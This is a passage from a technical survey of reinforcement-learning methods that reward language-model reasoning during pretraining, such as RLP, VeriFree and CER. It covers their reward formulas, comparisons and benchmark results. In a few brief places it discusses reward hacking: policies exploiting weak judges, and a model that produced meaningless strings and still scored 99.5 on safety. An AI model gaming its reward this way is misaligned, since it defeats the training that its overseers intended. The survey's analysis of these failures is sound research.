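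Next-token training was a weak baseline here because the models were trained to follow instructions before being trained on more raw web pages, the reverse of the usual order. The researchers attribute the lower scores to forgetting. A comparison in which the models trained on the raw text first would have been more informative.

Still, RLPT's gain over the cold start is consistent, at 2.5 to 2.8 points for all three models. The gain also remained after further reinforcement learning on mathematics problems with checkable answers. The 8B model then scored 64.14 with RLPT and 61.90 with only the cold start, and the other two models had similar leads. Evidence of this kind for RPT, which predicts single tokens, is less consistent.

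About a third of the 8B model's gain came from AMC23, a mathematics competition with only 40 problems. In the September 2025 experiments, which included the curated mathematics data, RLPT raised a 4B model's score on the AIME 2024 competition by 6.6 points. After the models with and without RLPT had both trained on checkable problems, the lead fell to 2.3 points, so the two kinds of training seem to overlap. None of the benchmarks in either version of the paper tests writing.

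### What the extra computing buys

RLPT takes far more compute than next-token training. For the 1.7B model, one pass through the data took 51 GPU hours with next-token training and would take 26,126 with RLPT, about 512 times as many. The actual RLPT run stopped after 6% of the data, which suggests it used around 1,600 GPU hours, roughly 30 times a full pass of next-token training.

RLPT also scored higher than next-token training when both used the same amount of computing, up to about 200 GPU hours. With that much computing, RLPT would get through less than 1% of the sentences, while next-token training could go through the whole collection almost four times. But next-token training was making the model worse, so beating it is not strong evidence for RLPT. The cold-start model scored 40.03 with no further training, and a full pass of next-token training lowered that to 38.45. A better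 test would spend the same computing on more instruction tuning or on problems with checkable answers.

The paper's comparison with two rival methods has a similar problem. On the 1.7B model, the paper reports averages of 42.59 for RLPT, 38.99 for RPT and 37.55 for RLP, which rewards thoughts that make the next token more likely. The researchers ran RPT themselves from the same cold start, but copied the RLP scores from the original paper. According to *RLP*, that model started from Qwen3-1.7B-Base without instruction tuning. Its average on the same eight scores rose from about 30.3 to 37.55.

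RLP therefore gained about 7 points over a raw model, while RLPT gained 2.6 points over a model that instruction tuning had already improved by nearly 11. These numbers can't show which method is better. The comparison with RPT is much fairer because both methods used the same data and starting point. RPT finished a point below the cold start and RLPT 2.6 points above it, which is reasonable evidence that whole sentences are better targets than single tokens on general web text. As in most such comparisons, the people who ran it were promoting one of the methods.

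### Judging a match and judging quality

The judge in RLPT decides whether two passages mean the same thing, not whether a passage is correct or good. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) draws this distinction for tests of language models and argues that matching is usually easier. There are exceptions, such as constructing a network with certain properties, where checking the properties directly may be simpler than working out whether two differently drawn networks are the same.

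Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026) measured how much a reference answer helps language-model judges in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*. They computed the correct answers to 755 questions about solar cells from a database of 45,441 devices, then had three models judge 4,530 written answers. The table shows how well each judge agreed with those correct answers, measured by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance.

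| Judge | With the reference answer | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.982 | 0.557 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.673 | 0.087 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.621 | 0.112 |

The difference would probably be smaller on most tasks. Many of these questions ask for statistics drawn from large numbers of research papers, which no judge could be expected to know, and comparing two numbers is easier than comparing two paragraphs. But the results show that a judge can be nearly perfect at matching answers to a reference answer and still be unreliable at assessing the same answers without one.

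Small judges make many errors even with a reference answer. Qwen3-8B accepted 17% of the wrong answers and rejected 7% of the right ones. If a judge with these error rates scored 1,000 predicted sentences, of which 100 were true matches, it would reward more incorrect predictions (about 153) than correct ones (about 93).

It is therefore surprising how well RLPT worked with weak judges. After 128 training steps, the 1.7B model averaged 41.69 with gpt-oss-120b as the judge, 41.49 with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and 41.08 with Qwen3-1.7B. Measured from the cold start, training with the two small judges produced about 88% and 63% of the gain from the large one. Perhaps their errors were fairly random and largely averaged out. The runs were also only a quarter as long as the main one, which gave the policy less time to learn to exploit a judge's weaknesses. The paper lists such reward hacking as a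 possible limitation.

### Letting the judge prefer something better

Even if the judge is perfectly accurate, a matching reward treats the original text as the best possible answer. If a web page continues with an insult or a false claim, the policy is rewarded for predicting it.

Self-Improving Pretraining does not require the generated text to match the original. Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, cut each document into a beginning and a continuation of 128 tokens. The policy, a Llama 2 model with 1.4 billion parameters, writes up to 16 continuations without reasoning first. A judge scores them, and online DPO (direct preference optimization) trains the policy to make the highest-scoring continuation more likely relative to the lowest. Unlike GRPO, online DPO can also learn from texts that the policy didn't write.

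The original continuation has a different role depending on what the researchers want to improve:

- For quality, it has no role in the reward. The judge compares the policy's continuations in pairs and picks the more coherent one, or the more factual and generally better one if both are coherent. Each continuation's score is the share of comparisons it wins.
- For safety, it is one more candidate. The judge decides whether each text is safe and also compares the candidates' quality.
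- For factuality, it is a reference. The judge looks for statements that contradict it or are otherwise false, but accepts differences that are merely creative. The researchers combine this score with the quality score.

Some of the safety experiments also use a rewriter, an 8-billion-parameter model trained to copy safe continuations and replace unsafe ones. Its rewrite can serve as a candidate or as a text for the policy to copy.

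The main results are for a model that had already had ordinary pre-training. Quality is the percentage of comparisons in which a judge preferred the trained model's text to the original model's. The other two rows are averages over several tests.

| Aim of training | Original model | More next-token training | Self-Improving Pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 50.0 | 49.0 | 86.3 |
| Factuality | 42.3 | 44.0 | 57.6 |
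| Safety | 76.9 | 75.5 | 91.1 |

The safety result shows the advantage over matching most clearly. The researchers chose web text with a lot of unsafe content, and next-token training on it made the model slightly less safe. With the judge, the model learned from the same documents to continue unsafe openings safely. In the runs where the original text was a candidate, the judge preferred the policy's own text more often as training went on, so the source no longer limited the quality of what the policy wrote.

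The run that scored 91.1 didn't use the rewriter, and adding its rewrites to the candidates gave 88.9. The rewriter mattered more when the researchers trained a model from scratch, because an untrained model's own continuations are too poor to be worth choosing. Training the model to copy the rewrites raised safety from 85.2 to 96.7, but the judge preferred its continuations to those of the original Llama model in only 1.6% of comparisons. Having the judge choose between the rewrite and the policy's own attempt raised this to 32.4%.

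### The reward becomes an opinion again

The quality figure of 86.3% should be read with care because the same judge model, gpt-oss-120b, awarded the training rewards and graded the final test, using the same instructions. It shows that the policy learned to write text that this judge rates highly. The paper also reports a score of 87.9% for "coherence", but the instructions for that test cover only which text has less repetition.

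Benchmarks with fixed answers provide more independent evidence. The average over eight of them rose from 47.6 to 50.8, a far smaller gain than the one in judged quality. Further next-token training instead lowered the average to 46.8. The trained 1.4B model won 86.3% of the judge's quality comparisons, while a Llama model with 8 billion parameters won only 66.1%, even though it scored much higher on the benchmarks, at 63.1.

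Training with the judge also improves only the qualities its instructions mention. Training for quality left factuality at 43.6, about the same as after next-token training, and training for safety lowered it to 38.0. In one experiment without a judge, Tan and colleagues trained the model on its own single rollouts until it produced only meaningless strings of words and symbols, which scored 99.5 on safety.

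Small changes in the instructions can greatly change the verdicts. The researchers tested several versions of the factuality instructions on 200 texts. With the original continuation as a reference, GPT-4o found definite errors in 94% of the model's continuations under the strictest version and 44% under the most lenient. When it judged the original texts without a reference, the figure ranged from 39.5% down to 1.5%. The researchers' choice of version therefore partly determined what counted as factual.

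Models can also favor qualities they weren't told to judge. When the researchers showed four models an original continuation and a deliberately damaged copy, the models tended to choose the one that seemed more complete, even if it fitted the context less well. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did little better than chance until the researchers trained it for the task. A judge that only checks for a match would be less open to this bias, since a complete-sounding text with the wrong meaning should still fail.

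The same team returned to matching in a separate experiment on reasoning. A teacher model inserted thoughts into web text, and a Llama model with 8 billion parameters learned to imitate them. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the Llama model when a judge decided that its continuation matched the real one. Its average score on five mathematics and science benchmarks rose from 22.2% after imitation to 33.9%. After further training on mathematics problems with checkable answers, the model scored 38.4% with the matching stage and 34.8% without it.

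On Qwen3-8B-Base, a stronger model, most of the gain from the matching reward only made up for what the imitation stage had lost. The average of the five scores fell from 59.0% to 42.9% after imitation, and reinforcement learning raised it to 59.5%.

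## Rewarding thoughts that make the next token more likely

The policy writes only a thought, and the trainer rewards it for its information gain, which is how much the thought raises the probability of the actual next token. This reward doesn't need the judge model that sentence prediction needs, and it avoids exact match's pull towards the most common word. Researchers at NVIDIA and three universities use it in *RLP* (Reinforcement Learning Pre-training), which appeared at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2026.

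### What information gain measures

Let $s$ be the text so far, $x$ the real next token and $c$ a thought. The information gain of the thought is

$$r(c) = \log p(x \mid s, c) - \log \bar{p}(x \mid s)$$

where $p$ is the model's probability after the thought and $\bar{p}$ is a baseline probability without one. Suppose the baseline gives the real token a probability of 0.2. A thought that raises this to 0.5 earns log(0.5/0.2) = 0.92, and a thought that lowers it to 0.1 earns log(0.1/0.2) = −0.69.

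One such reward depends heavily on which word the author happened to choose. The average over many texts is more informative. If the next token has true probabilities $p^*$, and $p_c$ stands for the model's probabilities after the thought, the average gain is

$$\sum_x p^*(x)\,\big[\log p_c(x) - \log \bar{p}(x)\big] = \mathrm{CE}(p^*, \bar{p}) - \mathrm{CE}(p^*, p_c)$$

CE is cross-entropy, $\mathrm{CE}(p^*, q) = -\sum_x p^*(x) \log q(x)$, which is also what ordinary next-token training reduces. A thought therefore has a positive average reward exactly when it improves the model's predictions. (This relies on the policy writing the thought without seeing the token.)

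In the earlier example, the text continues with "steps" 40% of the time, "examples" 35% and "methods" 25%. Suppose the baseline already predicts these probabilities. A thought containing a confident argument for "steps" might change them to 80%, 10% and 10%. Its reward would be 0.69 when the word is "steps", −1.25 when it is "examples" and −0.92 when it is "methods", for an average of −0.39. Exact match would have favoured this thought, but under information gain no thought can beat an accurate baseline on average.

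The policy could write many different thoughts at the same point, and its overall probability for a token is the average over all of them. Computing that average exactly is impossible, but the logarithm is a concave function, so Jensen's inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}_c\big[\log p(x \mid s, c)\big] \le \log \mathbb{E}_c\big[p(x \mid s, c)\big]$$

If the two thoughts in the first example are equally likely, the next token's log-probability averages −1.50 across them. Its probability averages 0.3, which has a log-probability of −1.20. The average gain over the baseline is 0.11, while averaging the predictions first gives a gain of 0.41. Training on the average gain thus raises a lower bound on how well the model would predict if it averaged its predictions over all its thoughts.

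The two sides are equal only if every thought gives the token the same probability. Two thoughts that each give 0.3 would score better than two that give 0.5 and 0.1, so the reward favours reliable thoughts over inconsistent ones. This seems reasonable because a model normally answers after a single thought.

### Earlier attempts

Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models*, treated the chain of thought as a latent variable. They wrote the probability of an answer $Y$ to a question $X$ as a sum over every possible thought $Z$:

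$$p(Y \mid X) = \sum_Z p(Y \mid X, Z)\, p(Z \mid X)$$

Nobody can compute this sum, or sample directly from the thoughts that best explain a known answer. Hu and colleagues trained a model to approximate that sampling by producing thoughts with probability proportional to their reward, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning tends to settle on a few high-scoring ones. Trained this way on ten labelled examples, a 6-billion-parameter model was 10.9 points more accurate at telling subjective sentences from objective ones than it was after supervised fine-tuning. But these reasoning experiments covered small tasks with known answers, and did not test whether a model could learn reasoning from ordinary documents this way.

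*Quiet-STaR* (Zelikman, Harik and colleagues, 2024) trained Mistral 7B on web pages, having it write a short thought after every token. Each thought was rewarded for how much better it predicted the next few tokens than the average thought at the same position. The reward covered several tokens so that it would depend more on the meaning of what followed than on the exact next word. Thoughts make the model's predictions worse at first, so a small extra network learned how much weight to give the prediction made after each thought.

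Training on technical web pages raised the model's accuracy on the GSM8K arithmetic problems from 5.9% to 10.9%, without training on such problems. Training on general web text instead raised it to 8.1%. The thoughts made little difference to predicting the average token and helped mostly with hard ones. Writing a thought at every position took a lot of computation, and the method had no way to limit thoughts to the positions where they were worthwhile. A follow-up, *Fast Quiet-STaR* (2025), trains the model in stages to work without written thoughts.

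*Language Models are Hidden Reasoners* (Chen, Feng et al., 2024) presents LaTRO, a method that uses longer thoughts and rewards them with the log-probability of the correct answer. Across three models, it raised accuracy by an average of 12.5 points on GSM8K but only 1 point on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice questions. The researchers kept the version of each model with the best test score, which somewhat inflates the results. LaTRO also needs questions paired with answers, so it can't learn from ordinary text.

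### How RLP works

RLP returns to ordinary text, but the policy thinks at only one position in each document. A training step works like this:

1. The trainer picks a random token in each of 512 documents. It shows the policy the text before that token, with instructions to think briefly about what should come next and then continue in the same style.
2. The policy writes 16 thoughts for each document, each up to 2,048 tokens long.
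3. The current model computes the log-probability of the real token after each thought.
4. A slowly updated copy of the model computes the log-probability of the same token without a thought. Subtracting this gives the reward.
5. Training makes the thoughts with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

With $G$ thoughts per document, the advantage of thought $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{G}{G-1}\,(r_i - \bar{r})$$

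where $\bar{r}$ is the group's average reward. If the thoughts that gave probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1 were the whole group, their advantages would be +1.61 and −1.61. Unlike the GRPO formula, this one doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so a group with nearly equal rewards produces only a small update.

RLP trains the model only on the tokens of its thoughts. It never directly trains the model to give the real next token a higher probability, but the model's predictions can still change because the same network writes the thoughts and predicts the token.

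After each step, the baseline copy moves a thousandth of the way towards the current model. The researchers say a frozen copy would fall too far behind, which would make gains artificially easy. They argue that if the copy kept up completely, the rewards would collapse towards zero and encourage degenerate strategies. They describe the lag as a protection against reward hacking.

In the algorithm as printed, the baseline has no effect on training. All 16 thoughts for a document share the same baseline, so subtracting the group's average removes it. In the paper's example, rewards of −0.8, −0.6, −0.5 and −0.3 give advantages of −0.33, −0.07, +0.07 and +0.33. If the baseline's log-probability were lower by 1, the rewards would be 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7, and the advantages would be the same.

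The researchers tried four update speeds for the copy. Average scores ranged from 38.8 to 39.5, and the speed they chose had the highest. These differences are noise unless their code differs from the printed algorithm.

RLP also can't teach a model when not to think. Every rollout contains a thought, and if all the thoughts make the prediction worse, training still reinforces the least harmful one. The paper defends this by correctly showing that moving probability from worse thoughts to better ones raises the expected reward, but the policy can't skip the thought, even where skipping it would improve the prediction.

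In the paper's experiments, RLP seems to have been a separate stage with no next-token loss, applied to models that had already gone through ordinary pre-training. The paper is inconsistent about this. Its introduction describes an algorithm that alternates reinforcement updates with standard likelihood training, and NVIDIA's web page for *RLP* describes the objective as one that "augments" next-token prediction. But the method section rules out a next-token loss, and neither the formal objective nor the printed algorithm contains one. This second account is more believable because it is more specific.

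### Results on a small model

The main experiment used Qwen3-1.7B-Base and a billion tokens of academic papers, mathematics textbooks and web data. The comparison model continued next-token training on the same tokens. All versions then had the same post-training, which consisted of supervised fine-tuning on worked reasoning and reinforcement learning on mathematics problems.

| Overall average | Base model | Continued pre-training | RLP |
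|---|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | 30.32 | 30.85 | 36.03 |
| After post-training | 39.34 | 39.90 | 42.51 |

RLP's lead over continued pre-training shrank from 5.2 points to 2.6 after post-training. Keeping half of the lead is still a good sign, but the abstract's claim that the gains "compound" with post-training is misleading.

The average combines five mathematics tests with three multiple-choice tests that the paper groups as science: MMLU, MMLU-Pro and GPQA. The multiple-choice tests make up two-thirds of the average because they count twice, once with a single answer per question and once averaged over four attempts. The mathematics averages are too low because they equal the sum of the five scores divided by six. Correcting this raises each overall figure by about 2 points but barely changes the gaps between them.

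Continued pre-training did nearly as well as RLP in mathematics, averaging 30.8 against 31.7. It fell behind mainly because its MMLU score dropped from 50.1 to 42.0, while RLP raised the score to 56.1. As with RLPT, part of RLP's lead over next-token training comes from next-token training making the model worse.

RLP needs much more computing per document, so the researchers also ran a test with equal computing. RLP trained on 170 million tokens of a reasoning dataset, and the comparison model did next-token training on 6 billion. RLP averaged 43.36, next-token training 38.04 and the base model 34.19. (These averages leave out one hard mathematics test, so they are higher than those in the table. The appendix in places quotes 42.13 and 35.60 for this comparison, but the results table assigns those numbers to runs on other data.)

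The researchers argue that giving the comparison model 6 billion tokens is generous, since generating a token takes about a third of the compute needed to train on one. But they don't count the compute used to train on the thoughts after generating them. Including it would bring RLP's total to roughly 6 billion tokens if the thoughts are full length, so the comparison seems fair but not generous. RLP also beat RPT, the exact-match method, when both calculated rewards for the same number of tokens.

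### Larger models and what the training changes

For the 12-billion-parameter experiment, the researchers applied RLP on 250 million tokens to a version of Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2 already trained on 19.8 trillion. They compared the resulting model with the same model after 20 trillion tokens of ordinary training.

| Test | Standard | RLP | Standard, post-trained | RLP, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
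| Overall average | 42.81 | 61.32 | 65.31 | 68.09 |
| MATH500 | 79.95 | 78.68 | 83.47 | 87.05 |
| AMC23 | 70.63 | 57.19 | 62.19 | 75.00 |
| MMLU | 54.12 | 78.76 | 73.55 | 78.17 |
| MMLU-Pro, four attempts | 27.13 | 55.76 | 73.21 | 66.96 |
| GPQA, four attempts | 22.47 | 48.86 | 52.15 | 49.62 |

RLP raised the overall score by 18.5 points but lowered the scores on two of the four mathematics tests, including a 13.4-point drop on AMC23, a small test. After post-training, RLP led on all four mathematics tests and on the single-answer science scores. The standard model scored higher on the science questions averaged over four attempts, 66.9 to 64.8.

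Much of the initial gain probably came from drawing out abilities the model already had. Before post-training, the standard model did about as well on GPQA as random guessing among four options, and it scored 27% on MMLU-Pro. Post-training raised its MMLU-Pro score to 73%, but is unlikely to have taught it that much about the test's 14 subjects. More likely, the model learned to reason before answering and to give its answer in the expected form, which is much the same habit that RLP trains.

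Other results fit this explanation. The 170-million-token runs on the small model lasted 200 steps, which means that the trainer calculated rewards for only about 102,000 tokens. That is very little from which to learn new facts or methods. The choice of text also made little difference. Six datasets, from olympiad mathematics to web data, all produced averages between 41.4 and 43.4. The researchers conclude that RLP can find a reasoning signal in any kind of text, but a general habit of reasoning first would produce the same pattern. (The web data consisted of question-and-answer pairs from web pages, so it was less ordinary than it sounds.)

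The length of the thoughts mattered far more. The small model averaged 34.0 before training. After training with thoughts limited to 64 tokens, it averaged only 11.5, presumably because it had learned to write too little before answering. With a limit of 512 tokens it averaged 24.7, and with 2,048 it averaged 42.2. A run with random rewards would help show how much of the benefit comes from the information gain and how much from practice at writing long thoughts.

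Drawing out existing ability is still useful, and RLP did it without answers or a judge. For both models, RLP kept a lead of about 3 points after post-training, which is the better estimate of what it adds. RLP also raised the average score of Qwen3-14B-Base, a much stronger model at the start, from 60.66 to 65.00, but the researchers report no comparison after post-training for that model.

All these tests have short answers that a program can check, and none involves writing. One of the paper's sample thoughts shows why the results may not carry over to writing. A news report about a school competition to design Christmas ornaments breaks off after "The four winning classes will". In the thought, the model correctly infers that the article is about to give a detail, such as what the classes receive, and recommends keeping the neutral tone. This plan suits the rest of the sentence, but the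 reward depends only on the next token. If that token is "be" rather than "receive", a good plan could easily get a lower reward than a poor one.

### Use in released models

NVIDIA's reports on its later Nemotron 3 models give no sign that RLP became part of the company's regular training. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes the company's first effort to scale up reinforcement learning in post-training. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) also describes reinforcement learning in post-training, with separate stages for verifiable rewards, software engineering tasks and human feedback.

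The largest of the three models has 550 billion parameters. According to *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA pre-trained it on 20 trillion tokens, extended the length of text it could handle, and then began supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. During pre-training the model also learned to predict more than one token ahead, using extra prediction layers rather than written thoughts.

Slow training may be one reason. In the RLP paper's timing test, an RLP step took 2.25 times as long as a supervised fine-tuning step on the same number of documents, even though RLP calculated a reward for only one token per document. Companies that keep their training methods secret could still be using something similar.

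## Rewarding reasoning by the likelihood of a full reference answer

RLP scores a thought only on the next token. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 instead score it on a complete reference answer from the data. They measure how probable the thought makes that answer, so they don't need a rule or judge model to decide whether the policy's own answer is correct.

In most of these methods, the policy reads a question and writes a thought followed by an answer. The trainer then replaces that answer with the reference answer and runs the model over the result to get the probability of each reference token. This scoring takes a single pass because the model doesn't have to generate anything. For the method in *NOVER* (2025), it takes only about 5% of the training time.

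Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* that replacing the policy's answer with the reference answer can change the tokens at the end of the thought, because the last character before the answer can merge into different tokens depending on what follows it. They therefore cut the thought one character earlier, and training was unstable when they didn't.

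### From token probabilities to a reward

Let $x$ be the question, $z$ the thought and $y^*$ the reference answer, with $p_1, \dots, p_n$ the probabilities of its tokens after the thought. VeriFree, the method of Zhou and colleagues, multiplies them:

$$R = \pi(y^* \mid x, z) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p_t$$

Suppose a checker gives a reward of 1 to a single correct string and 0 to everything else. If the policy would write that string 30% of the time after a certain thought, the average reward for that thought is 0.3. VeriFree uses the 0.3 directly instead of sampling one answer and getting 1 or 0. Zhou and colleagues prove that this leaves the average update unchanged and never makes updates noisier. The equivalence no longer holds when several strings are correct, such as 8/5 and 1.6.

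A product of token probabilities is very sensitive to single tokens. Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, compare token probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9 with 0.05, 0.7 and 0.9. The products are 0.0063 and 0.0315, a fivefold difference that a synonym alone might cause. The averages are 0.537 and 0.550, and RLPR uses the average as its reward.

RLPR also subtracts the average token probability that the answer gets without a thought, and replaces negative results with zero. The subtraction alone would cancel out under GRPO, like the baseline in RLP. Replacing negative results does have an effect, because it gives the same reward to every thought that is worse than not thinking.

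JEPO, the method of Tang and colleagues, uses the log-probability of the answer, as does the later *GeneralThinker* (2026). Its simplest version raises the same kind of lower bound as RLP, but for a whole answer. The version that worked better averages the probabilities from $m$ thoughts before taking the logarithm:

$$\log\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \pi(y^* \mid x, z_i)\right)$$

With more thoughts, this gets closer to the answer's log-probability averaged over everything the policy might have thought.

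NOVER ranks the rollouts in a group by the perplexity of the reference answer. For tasks with one objectively correct answer, only the best rollout gets a reward. For open-ended tasks, the rewards fall in equal steps from 1 for the best of eight rollouts to 1/8 for the worst. NOVER uses ranks because improvements in perplexity varied so much between examples that training became unstable.

### Reinforcing the thought and imitating the answer

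The reference answer can affect training in two ways, which the gradient of VeriFree's objective shows:

$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}_z[\pi(y^* \mid x, z)] = \mathbb{E}_z\Big[\underbrace{\pi(y^* \mid x, z)\,\nabla \log \pi(z \mid x)}_{\text{reinforces the thought}} + \underbrace{\pi(y^* \mid x, z)\,\nabla \log \pi(y^* \mid x, z)}_{\text{imitates the answer}}\Big]$$

The first part makes a thought more likely according to its reward. In practice, VeriFree first subtracts the average reward of the other thoughts in the group. The second part is supervised fine-tuning on the reference answer, placed after the policy's own thought. Its weight is the probability of the answer given that thought, so the policy learns to imitate the answer mainly after thoughts that already make it likely.

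The simplest version of JEPO uses

$$\log \pi(y^* \mid x, z)\,\nabla \log \pi(z \mid x) + \nabla \log \pi(y^* \mid x, z)$$

JEPO gives imitation the same weight after a bad thought as after a good one. Zhou and colleagues object that this could teach poor reasoning. If a thought concludes that seven apples are left when the answer is six, JEPO still trains the model to write "six" after it. Tang and colleagues suspect that strong imitation causes a similar problem on short mathematics answers by making the model memorize them, so they made the weight adjustable. Values up to 0.01 worked best for short answers, but long ones needed a weight of about 1.

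RLPR and NOVER have no imitation part. They reinforce the whole rollout, including the answer the policy wrote, even though the likelihood score depends only on the thought. If a thought points clearly to six and the policy then writes "seven", training reinforces the "seven" as well.

### A 300-token answer under each reward

Suppose a reference answer has 300 tokens and each has a probability of 0.5 after an ordinary thought. A better thought raises the probability of ten tokens to 0.9 and leaves the rest unchanged.

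| Score of the reference answer | Ordinary thought | Better thought |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 4.9 × 10⁻⁹¹ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁸⁸ |
| Log-probability | −207.9 | −202.1 |
| Average token probability | 0.500 | 0.513 |
| Perplexity | 2.00 | 1.96 |

The better thought multiplies the sequence probability by 1.8¹⁰, or about 357, but a model trained with VeriFree would learn nothing from it because both rewards and the weight on imitating the reference answer are practically zero. Rescaling the rewards afterwards wouldn't help, since 32-bit floating-point arithmetic would round both probabilities to exactly zero. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026), a comparison by Meta researchers, also predicts no learning when the reference answer starts with almost no probability. Zhou and colleagues trained only on answers of fewer than seven tokens. A six-token answer with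 the same token probabilities would have a usable reward of 0.016.

Log-probability preserves the difference, which is 5.9. Suppose JEPO samples three ordinary thoughts and the better one. Its simplest version compares the reference answer's log-probability after each thought with the average after the other three, which gives the better thought +5.88 and each ordinary thought −1.96. The second version averages the probabilities before taking the log and scores each thought by how much it changes the result. The better thought then gets +4.50 and each ordinary thought −0.28, so ordinary thoughts lose little when another thought succeeds. In both versions, JEPO then rescales and clips the values.

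RLPR's reward rises by only 0.013. GRPO could rescale this difference to a normal size, but RLPR drops questions whose rewards vary much less than usual. If only one of eight rollouts gets this higher reward, the standard deviation is 0.004, so RLPR would probably discard the question unless rewards for most other questions varied just as little.

The average also gives little weight to a decisive word. If one token's probability fell from 0.5 to zero, the average would drop only to 0.498, while the log-probability would fall without limit. The small drop is helpful when the token is one of several synonyms, but harmful when it is "not" or a digit in the result.

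NOVER's ranking ignores the size of the gap, so the better thought should simply come first. But the method adjusts the perplexity for the length of the thought, $|z|$:

$$P = \exp\left(\frac{-\frac{1}{n}\sum_t \log p_t}{1 + \log |z|}\right)$$

The adjustment is meant to correct a length bias, but as printed it favours longer thoughts. If the better thought has 100 tokens, an ordinary thought of 120 tokens has a slightly lower adjusted perplexity and outranks it. NOVER also gives a separate efficiency reward to rollouts that beat others on both perplexity and length, but that wouldn't help here because the better thought no longer has the lower perplexity.

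### Scoring the answer the policy actually wrote

Conditional Expectation Reward (CER) uses probabilities to judge the policy's own answer. Xiao, Xu and Cao (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward*, ask how likely the policy is to reach the reference answer from the kind of thought that leads to the answer it gave. With thoughts $z_1, \dots, z_m$ for the same question, the reward for an answer $y$ is

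$$R(y) = \frac{\sum_j \pi(y \mid x, z_j)\,\pi(y^* \mid x, z_j)}{\sum_j \pi(y \mid x, z_j)}$$

This is a weighted average of the reference answer's probability, in which a thought counts for more if it makes $y$ likely.

One of their examples asks whether quantum physics is deterministic, and the reference answer is "No". Suppose, with invented numbers, that "No" has a probability of 0.8 after one thought and 0.1 after another. "Quantum physics is not deterministic" has probabilities of 0.1 and 0.01 after the same two thoughts, so its reward is (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.01 × 0.1)/0.11 = 0.74. "Yes", with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.7, gets a reward of only 0.11. The correct paraphrase gets a high reward because the thought that makes "No" likely also makes the paraphrase more likely, whereas exact match would give it a reward of zero.

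Wrong answers can benefit in the same way. Another question was how many positive multiples of 7 below 1,000 end in 3. The correct answer, 14, earned 0.752, but 13 still earned 0.313, while 94 earned almost nothing. Xiao and colleagues attribute the middle score to 13 being numerically close to 14, but the formula doesn't measure numerical distance. A more direct explanation is that similar reasoning leads to both answers, perhaps because of a counting slip at the end.

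CER doesn't solve the problem of long answers. It averages sequence probabilities, so it can't exceed the largest of them, which is 1.8 × 10⁻⁸⁸ in the 300-token example. It also needs the probability of every answer after every thought. With 16 rollouts this takes up to 272 passes per question, though fewer when answers repeat.

### Results on short answers

Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3 base models on about 61,000 questions from WebInstruct, a collection of questions and answers from many subjects. Their main baseline used the same kind of reinforcement learning with a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to check answers. The table gives accuracy on MMLU-Pro.

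| Model size | Before training | Trained checker | VeriFree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 33.3 | 47.0 | 46.9 |
| 4B | 47.2 | 63.0 | 63.5 |
| 8B | 59.8 | 65.9 | 67.2 |

VeriFree also led by 0.3 to 0.9 points on SuperGPQA. It therefore did about as well as training with a checker, without needing one. A model trained without mathematics questions still improved on mathematics tests. In a separate experiment, adding other correct forms of each answer helped slightly, which suggests that relying on one form does little harm when answers are this short.

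Yu and colleagues used RLPR to train Qwen2.5-7B on 77,000 non-mathematical questions from the same source, with no limit on answer length. The model's average score on seven benchmarks rose from 40.9 to 53.6. Training with rule-based checking reached 52.6, a published model trained with a checker model scored 52.0, and their own run of VeriFree scored 49.4. RLPR also beat rule-based training on a Llama model (42.3 to 38.5) and a small Gemma model (26.0 to 25.3).

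When they replaced the average token probability with sequence likelihood, the score on TheoremQA, which tests the use of theorems in science and mathematics, fell from 55.4 to 33.5. The untrained model had scored 41.4, so training with this version of the reward lowered the score. This fits the arithmetic above, since one improbable token can dominate the likelihood of a longer answer.

Yu and colleagues also tested the reward itself on 100 questions, using sampled responses that people had marked right or wrong. Average token probability separated right responses from wrong ones better than the trained checker did, even when the probabilities came from a model with only 0.5 billion parameters. This is direct evidence that the score tracks correctness, though only on questions with a definite answer.

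Xiao and colleagues compared more of the rewards under the same conditions. They trained on 50,000 university-level WebInstruct questions outside mathematics and averaged their results over six benchmarks.

| Reward | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 30.8 | 38.9 |
| VeriFree | 44.9 | 48.4 |
| Exact match | 46.5 | 49.5 |
| Rule-based checking | 47.6 | 51.7 |
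| Trained checker | 47.7 | 51.8 |
| CER | 48.7 | 52.3 |

CER's lead over the trained checker is small, and CER was slightly behind rule-based checking when both models trained on mathematics problems. It also took 67 hours for the 4B model, compared with 58 for the checker. Using four thoughts instead of 16 to compute each reward cut CER's time to 56 hours and still gave an average of 48.0.

VeriFree did worse than a trained checker here, but about as well or better in its own paper. In both RLPR and CER, the new method beats the older one, but the new method's developers ran the comparison. It is safer to conclude that likelihood rewards can roughly match checkers on short answers than that any one likelihood reward is clearly best.

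Tang and colleagues tested JEPO on short answers by training Llama 3.1 models on MATH, a set of competition problems, and comparing it with reinforcement learning that used a symbolic algebra program to check answers. Training with the checker gave higher accuracy on the training problems, but the version of JEPO that averages probabilities did about as well on new ones. With the 70-billion-parameter model, this version reached around 70% accuracy on the test set, slightly higher than training with the checker.

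### Results on longer answers

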